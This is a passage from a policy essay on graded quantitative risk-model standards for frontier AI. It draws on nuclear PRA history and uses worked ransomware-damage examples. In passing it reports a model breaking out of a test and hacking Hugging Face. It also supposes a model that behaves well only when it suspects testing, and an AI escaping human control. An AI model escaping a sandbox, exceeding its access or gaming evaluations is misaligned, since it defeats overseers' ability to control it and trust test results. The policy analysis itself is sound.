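A grade doesn't specify which extra evidence a particular decision needs, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists requirements for each use. Its *Attributes of Full Scope Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment (PSA) for Applications* (2016) uses "PSA" for what Americans call a PRA. It describes general attributes that any model of a plant's overall safety should have, and adds special attributes for particular uses, such as planning maintenance or changing the plant's operating rules. The 2006 version started from the American Category II requirements.

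An owner that follows the IAEA can look up what a planned use will require before building the model. The American categories leave more of that to judgment, but they allow estimates that take less work where these are good enough. Requiring at least Category II for everything would be too strict for frontier AI, where many estimates can't reach it yet. It is probably better to keep two grades and add a few special requirements for each kind of decision.

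### Six decisions about an AI model

| Decision | What a mistake could lead to | Can the developer undo it? | Grade | Special requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | Theft of a more powerful model, or harm during training | Yes, unless someone steals the weights | Category I | A forecast, and tests at set points in the run |
| Use a model internally | Harm by agents with wide access to the developer's systems | Mostly | Category I for propensity, Category II for monitoring | A count of opportunities |
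| Limited release | Misuse by approved users or through stolen accounts | Yes, by closing access | Category I | Evidence on who can get access |
| General release | Misuse by anyone | Partly, since past damage remains | Category II, unless the Category I bound is below the limit | An allowance for attackers who switch methods |
| Loosen a safeguard | An unnoticed rise in misuse | Yes, once someone notices | Category II for that safeguard | Tests with the old and new settings |
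| Release the weights | Misuse by anyone, for years | No | Category II for all leading factors | No credit for safeguards that users can remove |

For internal use, the Category I propensity is 1, so the safety argument depends mainly on monitoring and access limits, which need the better evidence.

A limited release lets a developer proceed with weaker evidence. The NRC similarly expects owners to phase in a change when they are less certain about its effects, and lets them compensate for low confidence by restricting the change. If criminals with stolen accounts made up at most 5% of all groups, the Category I bound on added damage would fall from $412 million ($432 million minus the $20 million baseline) to about $21 million.

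Loosening a safeguard requires Category II because a low estimate of the safeguard's benefit, which is cautious when the developer installs it, understates the harm of removing it. In the running example, Category I evidence supports a credit of only 36% for a filter, which implies that removing it would raise the damage by $12.2 million a year. If the filter really stops 80% of the added damage, the increase would be $27.2 million a year.

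Published weights are the hardest case because people will keep using and modifying the model for years. A developer may be able to defend an upper bound on the number of attackers over the next six months, but is unlikely to be able to defend one for that whole period.

### Forecasts before a training run

Before training, there is no model to test, so no developer can meet Category II, which requires evidence about the model in use. The developer has to forecast the new model's abilities from the abilities of earlier models, the planned increase in computing power, and other planned improvements.

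Suppose the current model gives criminals a 3% success rate and the developer expects 6% from the next one. With 120 groups making 15 attempts each, the expected damage would be $108 million a year. If the developer's past forecasts were too low by up to a factor of two, the upper value should be 12%, which gives $216 million. The developer can make this correction only if it wrote down its earlier forecasts before each run and compared them with the results, so a standard should require such a record.

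A trend in success rates can't reveal a kind of attack that no earlier model could attempt. The developer should therefore test the partly trained model at set points and decide in advance which results would stop the run. The developer can still hold back the finished model, so it doesn't have to determine whether release would be safe before it starts training. The scenarios that matter when deciding whether to start are theft of the weights and harm that the model causes during training and testing.

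That separation is a little oversimplified, because a company that has paid for a large training run will be under pressure to release the result. The forecast should also cover which safeguards a release would need and whether they can be ready in time.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Anthropic faced this decision in November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time, so it moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. Rojas adds that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

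Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. OpenAI, by contrast, paused its own training earlier in the year after its models broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Neither company needed a precise estimate to justify waiting, because an unwise start could lead to a theft that nobody can reverse, while an unnecessary delay only loses time. Amodei does call six weeks very substantial when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Still, a standard that required a full risk model before a developer could slow down would discourage caution. The NRC's lighter treatment of changes that clearly reduce risk is the right precedent.

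The decision to start in January needs more evidence than the decision to wait. The announcement describes the new standard in words, so outsiders can't easily judge whether Anthropic has reached it. A risk model would at least show how much the extra weeks had reduced the risk. In the running example, a 5% yearly chance of theft contributes $1.7 million of expected damage. Better security that cut the chance to 1% would reduce this to $340,000.

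*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new AI model to improve future models. Two weeks is long enough for a lot of automated testing. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs and testers can do 5,000 runs a day (both figures are hypothetical), they have a 39% chance of seeing the behavior on the first day and a 99.9% chance within 14 days. But the wait is too short for a laboratory trial or for an outside assessment like METR's, which took eleven weeks. It also offers little protection against a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. A two-week wait therefore suits a Category I decision that the developer can reverse.

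### Who sets the limit, and in what units

Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wants rules that would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security also improve. Somebody would have to decide how much improvement is enough. Touzet and colleagues outline an arrangement in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They leave the choice of limits to policymakers. Nuclear power has a similar division of labor, in which the societies' standard governs the quality of the PRA and the NRC sets the limits.

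Neither the EU Code nor SB 53 sets a numerical limit on expected harm from an AI model. The NRC derived its limits from a goal that nuclear plants should add no more than 0.1% to the other risks people face. For AI, a limit derived this way would depend heavily on which other risks count. Using the $20 million ransomware baseline, the limit would be $20,000 a year, which almost no useful model could meet. If all crime cost $50 billion a year (also a made-up figure), the same percentage would allow $50 million.

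Regulators would need to limit both the damage each AI model adds and the total. If ten developers each added $9 million of damage a year, each would meet a $10 million limit, but together they would add $90 million. The NRC can apply its limit on the total to one plant at a time, but AI models all affect the same pool of victims, and no single developer can see or control the total.

Expected damage in dollars is also a poor measure of catastrophic risk. A certain loss of $100 million a year and a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of losing $100 billion have the same expected value, but few people would find them equally acceptable. The standard could set a separate limit on the probability of the worst outcomes, much as nuclear practice sets stricter limits for large early releases. This limit could apply to outcomes that meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophe.

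### The ransomware estimate against two limits

Suppose a regulator limits total expected ransomware damage to $500 million a year. The Category I bound of $432 million is below that, so the developer needs no further evidence about ransomware. If the upper value for just one factor were 16% too low, correcting it would push the bound over the limit. But the bound is already pessimistic, and even if all the errors move together, the chance that expected damage exceeds $500 million is only about 4%.

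If the limit is $100 million, the same bound is too crude to show whether the AI model's risk is acceptable. The developer can improve its estimate of uplift, its evidence on safeguards, or both. The table shows the expected total for each combination, without counting theft of the weights or criminals who switch to other AI models.

| Estimate of uplift (made-up figures) | No credit for safeguards | Category I credit (36%) | Category II credit (80%) |
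|---|---|---|---|
| Category I bound | $432 million | $284 million | $102 million |
| Category II mean, errors moving together | $120 million | $84 million | $40 million |
| Category II mean, separate evidence for each factor | $70 million | $52 million | $30 million |

Better evidence on safeguards alone brings the total to $102 million, just over the limit. Better evidence on uplift alone brings it to $120 million, but the developer can then add the cheap 36% credit for the filter and reach $84 million. If the two studies cost about the same, the uplift study is the better choice. But the decision then depends on the filter, because the total would reach $100 million if the filter removed only 20% of the added damage.

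### Audit levels and a third category

The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 instead grade how much confidence an outside audit can give.

| Level | Main feature | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies more on information from the company | Peak of current practice, recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, and a view of the whole company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
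| AAL-3 | Takes fewer of the company's statements for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A capability category concerns the quality of the analysis, while an assurance level concerns how sure outsiders can be that the developer has described it truthfully. A developer could carry out an excellent Category II analysis that nobody checks, or submit a crude Category I bound to a thorough audit. Brundage and colleagues base their recommended levels mainly on how advanced the company is. For a risk model, it makes sense to consider the decision as well, and to ask for AAL-2 before any general release or release of weights that depends on a Category II estimate.

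Two grades of analysis should be enough, even with four audit levels and even for decisions that nobody can undo. As late as 2018, the NRC acknowledged in its guide that some uses might need more than Category II for specific requirements. But Category III, which the nuclear committee dropped, mostly added detail on minor contributors. More detail on minor scenarios would do little for a developer about to release weights. The developer needs a longer time horizon, a wider margin and an independent check of the leading numbers, all of which special requirements and audits can supply.

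A grade that nobody can reach would also be impractical in a standard, because it would either block every decision that required it or attract so many exceptions that it lost its meaning. Brundage and colleagues include two unattainable levels partly to direct research towards them, which makes sense for a research agenda. The drafters could add a third category once several developers routinely meet the second and reviewers can point to decisions for which it was too weak.

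Sometimes a risk model cannot meet even Category I, because no one can defend an upper value. The standard should then state that the model cannot support the decision. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied combine probabilities with fixed rules for unacceptable events. A fixed rule, such as a ban on releasing weights in that situation, would not require an upper value.

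### A sample requirement for decisions

The version below is an illustration, not existing text.

| Grade | Illustrative supporting requirement |
|---|---|
| Category I | COMPARE the upper total with the limit. If it is within 20% of the limit, HAVE an independent reviewer check the reason for each upper value. DO NOT use the total to justify loosening a safeguard or releasing weights. Before training, RECORD a forecast and the test results that would stop the run. |
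| Category II | COMPARE the mean with the limit, under the main assumptions and each reasonable alternative. If an alternative exceeds the limit, RESTRICT the release, ADD a safeguard or COLLECT more evidence. Before releasing weights, COUNT the damage over the whole period of use. HALVE the limit if no outside body reviews the decision. |

Under this wording, the $84 million result would not be enough for a general release. If higher profits attracted newcomers and raised the number of groups from 100 to 200, the total would rise to $135 million. With the 80% credit for safeguards it would be $56 million, so the developer would need Category II evidence on both uplift and safeguards. The developer would also need an outside review, because the limit without one would be $50 million.

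## Which bodies could write the standard

The requirements drafted so far would cost developers money and sometimes delay a release, so whoever settles the wording will come under pressure. No single interest should be able to outvote the rest, and the body writing the standard should not depend on developers' goodwill for money or access. Its drafters need to understand both frontier AI and risk analysis, which few people do. Some of them must also have seen confidential evidence, because people who have never read a real red team's records are likely to ask for things that are impossible or trivial. The body must be able to amend the text within months. A regulator must also be ready to endorse the standard, since developers could otherwise ignore any part they disliked.

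These criteria conflict. Many of the people who know most about frontier AI work for its developers, and a balanced committee that answers public comments works more slowly than a small group of engineers.

### The committee behind the nuclear standard

ASME and the American Nuclear Society run a Joint Committee on Nuclear Risk Management. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organization that coordinates standards work in the United States, accredits the committee's procedures. ANSI checks that a committee includes the affected interests, invites public comment and deals with objections, but it doesn't check whether the technical content is right.

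ASME says that more than 200 professionals from four continents take part. The committee holds two formal meetings a year, and anyone may propose a revision. The 2024 edition needed approval from a board at each society and then from ANSI. Its roster lists 40 people on the main committee, including alternates and contributing members.

| Employer | People on the main committee |
|---|---|
| Plant owners | 8 |
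| Companies that design or build reactors | 9 |
| Consultants and individuals | 9 |
| Laboratories, universities and research institutes | 8 |
| Government and international agencies | 3 |
| Professional societies and the industry's trade association | 3 |

The industry therefore wrote much of its own standard. Both cochairs and both vice cochairs work for plant owners or reactor companies, and no listed employer is an environmental or consumer group. But no single company dominates, since even Westinghouse, which employs the most members, has only four of the 40 places. The one member from the NRC can argue for changes during drafting without committing the agency, which decides later what to endorse.

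For safety standards, ANSI's traditional test of balance is that no interest holds more than a third of the seats. Plant owners (20%) and reactor companies (22.5%) would pass as separate interests but fail as a single interest with 42.5%. An AI committee would have to decide whether developers and the cloud companies that invest in them are one interest or two. If they counted as two, they could together hold two thirds of the seats.

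Between editions, the committee can issue a "case", which adds or replaces requirements without revising the whole standard. The proposer writes it as a question and a reply, and explains why and how urgently it is needed. Users can apply the case after public review and approval by a supervisory board, but regulators and owners don't have to accept it. The alternative earthquake requirements that the NRC endorsed began as a case in 2017.

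The committee also issues formal interpretations of requirements. It publishes them in a database, and people who object can appeal. After an inquiry about walkdowns, in which analysts inspect a plant on foot, the committee added a clarification to the appendices of the 2022 edition.

An AI committee would need both tools even more. It could use a case to cover a new kind of agent tool while the next edition was still in draft, but it would have to meet far more often than twice a year.

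### International and professional standards bodies

The international standards organizations ISO and IEC share an AI committee called SC 42, which wrote both of the international AI standards discussed earlier. National standards bodies vote on its standards, so no company controls the outcome. Developers already take note of these standards, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach to risk as informed by ISO 42001. But an ISO standard usually takes about three years to develop. SC 42 also covers every kind of AI, and few of its delegates are likely to have seen a frontier developer's confidential tests. The committee would therefore be better suited to adopting a text that already works than to writing the first one.

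Its European counterpart, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, has the closest link to a regulator. The European Commission asked it for standards to support the AI Act. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company that meets the standard complies with the parts of the Act it covers. This amounts to endorsement, and it can extend to general-purpose models, for which the Act lets companies rely on codes of practice until a European standard exists. However, JTC 21 has concentrated on standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and it missed its original 2025 deadline for them.

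IEEE, the engineers' professional association, most resembles the two nuclear societies. Its procedures are accredited by ANSI, and its long-standing society for reliability engineers has members who already do much of the mathematics that a risk model needs. IEEE also has experience with a demanding regulator, since the NRC wrote an IEEE standard on reactor safety systems into its own rules. However, no AI regulator is waiting for a standard from IEEE, and developers have little reason to show it their secret evidence.

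### Government institutes

The American candidate is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *AISN #83* explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), CAISSI evaluates advanced AI models for safety and capabilities, and has a role in the government's framework for testing them before deployment. Standards work also fits the wider mission of NIST, where the center began. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page updated in September 2026, lists guidelines and standards as part of the agency's work.

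CAISI is vulnerable to political change and may have too few staff to write a standard. Reuters, citing a report in The Information, wrote in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House after coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move may give them more influence, but a standard has to outlast the administration that commissioned it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for federal rules, warns that a required assessment will constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If CAISI has to test each new model, it may have few people left to write requirements.

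Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a plan that comes close to standards work. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on October 12, 2026, it offers to work with developers and others on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". The plan responds partly to risks that now appear during development, before any release. AISI says it does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

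The institute couldn't impose requirements anyway. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) rate it as highly effective but point out that it has no legal power to compel companies to share their models. It depends on the companies' goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider this arrangement under threat. The institute might therefore hesitate to write a requirement that its most important partners opposed, since they could withdraw access.

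Cooperation between institutes could make each one less dependent on a single government or company. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that the institutes are particularly well placed because they combine technical expertise, the power to convene and a mandate to work abroad. It compares three possible groups: the countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI safety, a group that adds China, and one open to the whole world. So far a smaller group has done the practical work. In July 2026 AISI announced that a network of ten members, including the EU, Japan and Kenya, had completed its first best-practice guidance, about two years after the network began.

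### The developers' own bodies

The Frontier Model Forum has the most relevant technical reports of any candidate and can publish quickly. But its members and funders are the developers, so its reports are better used as drafts than as a finished standard. OpenAI is also working with the Appia Foundation. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia's aim as making safety practices work across companies, countries and the supply chain.

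A more ambitious plan began in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organization to test the most powerful AI systems before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was developing the idea with Anthropic and Google. They are modeling the organization on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers.

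Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they had decided to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

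Without government involvement, the comparison with FINRA mostly fails. American law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve most changes to its rules, and FINRA can fine members or bar them from the business. The three AI companies have not described any enforcement powers for their authority, and as far as the reports show, a member that disliked a requirement could leave. The authority could still be useful as a drafter, because it would have money and expertise, and its planned work on testing and auditors overlaps with much of what a risk-model standard needs.

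The table rates the candidates on the criteria. The ratings are judgments, and those for the planned authority are provisional.

| Body | AI expertise | Balance | Secret evidence | Speed | Independence | Regulator ready to endorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Partial | Strong | Weak | Weak | Partial | Partial |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Partial | Strong | Weak | Weak | Partial | Strong |
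| IEEE | Partial | Strong | Weak | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| CAISSI | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| UK AISI | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong | Partial | Weak |
| Frontier Model Forum | Strong | Weak | Partial | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Strong | Weak | Partial | Strong | Weak | Weak |

No candidate is strong on more than three of the six criteria. The formal standards bodies have balance, while the institutes and the developers' bodies have expertise and speed. The table omits risk analysis because only IEEE, with its reliability engineers, stands out in it. Any of the candidates would have to recruit risk analysts from fields such as nuclear power and insurance.

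### The Joint Commitment

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. As Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the four-point plan includes internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, staff with enough authority to oversee them, outside assessments, and an independent board committee to review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it.

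The Commitment could create demand for a standard, though it is not one itself. Six companies have agreed to outside assessments, and their assessors need a written standard to check them against. Duball says the Commitment describes the assessments only in broad terms. Two auditors could therefore apply quite different tests and both report that a company had complied.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the joint commitment as a path toward self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, though it leaves other questions open. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also described it as only a start.

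### Industry authorship and its critics

Developers have most of the knowledge needed to draft the standard, and they can pay for the work. Hassabis expects his proposed organization to need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract skilled staff and pay for computing. Developers can also agree on a text without waiting for a legislature. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* compares shared standards among the leading companies to building codes and fire standards, which have saved many lives.

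Building codes are a good precedent for letting industry help write the standard while public officials have the final say. The International Code Council publishes the main American model building code. Builders and manufacturers contribute their knowledge by proposing changes and arguing for them, but public officials cast the final votes. States and cities then turn the code into law.

Critics fear that developers will write rules that are too weak. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* accepts that developers' expertise should inform federal rules, but says that those who might benefit from weak oversight "cannot write the rules that bind them". ARI adds that developers have backslid on safety commitments over the past year. Stan reports that Bill Gates has called self-regulation insufficient for AI.

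The other fear is that large developers will write rules that only they can afford to follow. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He doesn't dispute that AI needs guardrails, but he questions who gets to write them and whose interests they protect.

Both fears could apply to the same standard. Suppose it required ten laboratory trials a year at $2 million each. The $20 million a year would hardly matter to Google but could seriously burden a smaller company, and the trials could still leave out the risks Google found most inconvenient. Category I offers smaller developers a cheaper route, but three large companies writing the standard alone would have little reason to keep that route practical.

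For a report on frontier AI security, the research institute RAND examined seven American compliance regimes, including those for nuclear, chemical and health care companies. RAND questions whether self-regulation is adequate when companies are under competitive pressure, but warns that overly strict government requirements could limit innovation and shut out small firms.

Another objection is that authorship matters less than consequences. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. He is right that even an excellent standard does little if nobody has to follow it. But liability and regulation both require some account of what a careful developer does. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar point about the federal blueprint,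 which states liability for severe harms as a single principle and leaves others to make it usable. American courts often accept compliance with a recognized standard as evidence of reasonable care, though not as proof, so a standard could matter in a lawsuit before any regulator endorsed it.

Plant owners and reactor companies hold more than 40% of the seats on the nuclear standard's committee, yet the standard is demanding, which weakens the claim that an industry can't be trusted to write any of its own rules. The main reason is probably that the NRC can refuse to accept a weak requirement. Giving AI developers the same share of seats would be much more dangerous if they could use whatever they wrote without anyone else's approval.

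### One author or a division of labor

Having a single public body write the standard would be simpler. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that a federal regulator set the standards itself, drawing on industry practice, government analysis and independent research. It would be clear who was responsible for a bad requirement, and there would be no gap between publication and endorsement. Standards could never fall below a level already set. This rule guards against lobbying, but it would need careful wording for risk models, because replacing an expensive test that no longer works with a cheaper one could look like a reduction even if the new test was better.

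The alternative is to split the work, as nuclear power does. The right-hand column is one possible arrangement and not an existing plan.

| Job | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Supply evidence and early drafts | Owners and their research institute | Developers, their joint bodies, AISI and CAISSI |
| Write and approve the text | Joint committee of two societies | An IEEE committee with developers in at most a third of the seats |
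| Accredit the procedure | ANSI | ANSI |
| Endorse the text, with exceptions | NRC | The EU's AI Office at first, and a US agency if Congress creates the authority |
| Check each risk model | Independent peers | Outside auditors |

This arrangement suits AI better because the candidates' strengths are unevenly spread. Also, if developers persuade the committee to accept a requirement it should have rejected, the regulator can endorse the rest of the standard without it. If a single body wrote the standard, such a mistake would take effect without this check.

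A third of a 40-seat committee is 13 seats. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers, and dividing the seats among them would give each two or three and leave none for smaller companies such as Cohere. The drafters could instead give each large developer one seat and divide the rest among smaller ones.

Confidential evidence is harder to obtain, because no developer will show its red-team records to a committee that includes its competitors. AISI and CAISI could help by describing what they have seen developers do, without naming them. If they reported that three developers had already tested all their safeguards together, the committee would know that a requirement to do so was achievable, without learning whose tests they were or what they found.

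Industry money is less of an obstacle than it seems, since the NRC recovers most of its budget from fees that plant owners must pay by law. Voluntary contributions are riskier because a company can stop paying after a decision it dislikes. If developers fund the committee, they should commit the money several years in advance to an organization they don't control.

The main argument against dividing the work is that it causes delay, since each body waits for the one before it. The EU Code suggests this delay is avoidable. Independent experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission judged it adequate about three weeks later. The Commission had taken part throughout, so it didn't have to start its review from scratch. A US agency could do the same by placing its staff on the drafting committee, as the NRC does.

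The United States has no agency to fill that role yet. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering giving the September agreement legal force. An agency with such authority could act fairly quickly, because a 1995 law directs federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards where practical instead of writing their own. Federal policy defines such standards by openness, balance, due process and a right of appeal, so a text written by three companies alone would probably not qualify.

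OpenAI wants more from government than its plan for a private authority suggests. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) set out the company's September 9 call for mandatory national safety requirements based on what AI models can do, and its support for state laws until Congress acts. Stan reports that by later that month OpenAI had also asked Washington to lead a push for global standards on AI systems that improve themselves. These positions are compatible with the plan if the private authority is a stopgap, but would conflict with it if Congress used the authority as a reason not to act.

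OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* argues that the United States needs a strong national system before it can lead on international standards. The EU's AI Office can already enforce rules against American developers that sell in Europe. Unless the US government acts soon, a European regulator will probably be the first to endorse a standard for these developers' risk models.

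## Whether a graded quantitative standard is premature

ASME published the first edition of the nuclear standard in 2002, 27 years after the first comprehensive PRA. By then its drafters had about a hundred PRAs to learn from, whereas frontier AI has only a handful of published risk models. Critics can reasonably say that there is too little data on harm, that numbers would give false confidence, that a standard would lock in poor methods, and that too few people can do the work. Reactor engineers faced the same four objections, which were partly right.

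### Too little data on harm

The objection that quantification is premature applies most clearly to estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), these estimates rest on theory and judgment about events that have never happened, and there is no standard method for producing them. Jackson and colleagues argue more broadly that established methods are of limited use for frontier AI. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and bound the ways their systems fail, whereas general-purpose AI works in open-ended settings. They still want better risk models.

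Experts once had similar doubts about reactors. In the 1960s Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, thought analysts could not yet be sure they had considered every failure mode and lacked adequate data on failure rates. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, by the NRC's historian, Wellock (2021), describes two estimates from that decade. A contractor with few operating records could show only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. Another estimate ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. Regulatory staff found these figures useless, and the AEC did not publish them. In 1972, when the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen of MIT to try again, Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

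Rasmussen's 1974 draft put the chance of a serious accident at about 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year. Counting accidents could not have confirmed a rate that low, because ruling out a higher one with 95% confidence would take about 51,000 accident-free reactor-years (3 × 17,000), or about five centuries with 100 reactors. His team instead broke accidents down into failures of valves, pumps and power supplies, for which some records existed, and combined the probabilities of those failures.

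AI developers can quantify much of a ransomware scenario, because companies and police record attacks and trials can measure success and speed. They can't do this for a scenario in which an AI model escapes human control, because most of the steps have never occurred. The objection that a quantitative standard is premature therefore applies much more to some scenarios than to others.

A standard can allow for this difference. The NRC later asked a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review Rasmussen's study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) advised analysts with poor data to map how an accident could unfold and state the limits of their knowledge, "without pressure to quantify" anything more than bounds. A standard that required a central estimate for every scenario would encourage analysts to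 produce more figures like 1 in 10 quadrillion.

### False precision and decisions already made

Touzet and colleagues, who favor quantification, warn of "quantitative bias", the tendency to give numbers too much weight even when their accuracy is doubtful. The final version of Rasmussen's work, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), is an example. Wellock shows that the AEC's leaders wanted it partly to persuade the public that reactors were safe. One commissioner added a comparison with everyday risks such as driving and flying, and that comparison became the executive summary.

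Lewis and colleagues considered the method sound but were certain that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. They blamed thin data, weak treatment of common-cause failures and faulty statistics, and they could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were. The electric power industry's institute disagreed, and its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the numbers were probably pessimistic and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

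The NRC sided mostly with Lewis. In January 1979 its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in which the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. It also supported wider use of PRA. Instructions to the staff set out which uses of PRA the evidence could support.

| Use | NRC instruction in 1979 |
|---|---|
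| Compare nuclear power with other risks | Only with an indication of the wide uncertainty |
| Rank accident sequences by importance | Allowed where the data are good enough for the comparison |
| Compare alternative designs or requirements | Allowed, if staff take account of the Lewis committee's criticisms |
| Estimate the absolute failure probability of a subsystem | Only with adequate data, and with quantified uncertainty or a conservative analysis |
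| Use the study's event probabilities as the main basis for a regulatory decision | Not allowed |

Ten weeks later, a reactor core partly melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. The study had found that small leaks and human error contributed heavily to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained in 1978 that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. So the study's ranking of accidents proved useful even though its estimate of total risk was unreliable.

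The study also shows that risk estimates do not always help the people who commission them. The AEC's commissioners approved the full study after Rasmussen gave them a rough estimate of one in a million for an accident with serious health consequences. The draft then put the probability of a core melt at 1 in 17,000, which they had not expected.

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI ask readers to treat their work much as the NRC treated the 1975 study. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now, but publish them so that experts can see precisely where they disagree, which is much harder with a rating such as "moderate". Critics could reasonably cite this advice to argue that a standard is premature for comparing a total with a legal limit. But to help decide which scenario to study next or which safeguard to improve, the figures need to be right only relative to each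 other.

In the ransomware example, whose numbers are all made up, suppose each successful attack costs three times as much as the developer assumed. The $84 million estimate that passed the $100 million limit should then have been $252 million, which fails. But a safeguard that removes 80% of the added damage is still better than one that removes 36%. Relative comparisons are not always reliable, because an error that affects only one option does not cancel out. The developer should therefore have to name the assumptions that both options share.

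A standard cannot stop executives from deciding first and ordering the analysis afterwards, but it can make this more awkward by requiring them to record the limit, and the result that would change their minds, before they see the estimate. The NRC told its staff to distribute the 1975 study only with the Lewis report. An AI standard could similarly forbid developers from quoting a total without its range and grades. Qualitative ratings need such rules at least as much, since a company can call a risk "low" without saying what would have made it "high".

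### Frozen methods

The Carnegie report on SB 53 warned that acting too early could entrench policies that don't work. There is some support for this worry in nuclear practice, where the NRC still endorses the 2009 edition of the standard for most American reactors.

The same argument arose over the first edition. On June 28, 2000, the writing team defended a draft before a subcommittee of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The transcript is the NRC's *Reliability and Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2000). A 1999 draft had drawn more than 2,000 comments, many of them complaints that it was too prescriptive. Someone had counted over 900 uses of the word "shall". The team responded by adding the high-level requirements and the three categories and removing most of the instructions on method.

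Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis committee and helped write the standard, described its rule as "what to do, and not how to do it". About a hundred PRAs already existed, and he didn't want the standard to fault their authors just for choosing a different method. But he added that prescribing one method might be useful if several were equally good and nobody had yet done a PRA.

That remark is a problem for anyone who wants to leave the method open in AI, where hardly anybody has done the work yet. A single method would make developers' totals easier to compare, but the candidate methods are probably not equally good, and nobody knows which is best. A committee could let developers choose their own methods but also have each of them analyze one shared scenario twice, once with its own method and once with a prescribed one. If a developer's two results differed by a factor of ten,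 readers would know how much its choice of method mattered.

George Apostolakis, who chaired the hearing, feared that the standard would limit what the regulator could ask for. Federal policy encourages agencies to use national standards, and the draft listed typical uses for each category. An owner might insist that Category I was enough for a listed use and refuse to answer further questions. The drafters agreed to reconsider the listed uses. An AI standard that links grades to decisions should state that the grades are minimums and that a regulator may ask for more.

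### Trial editions and new methods

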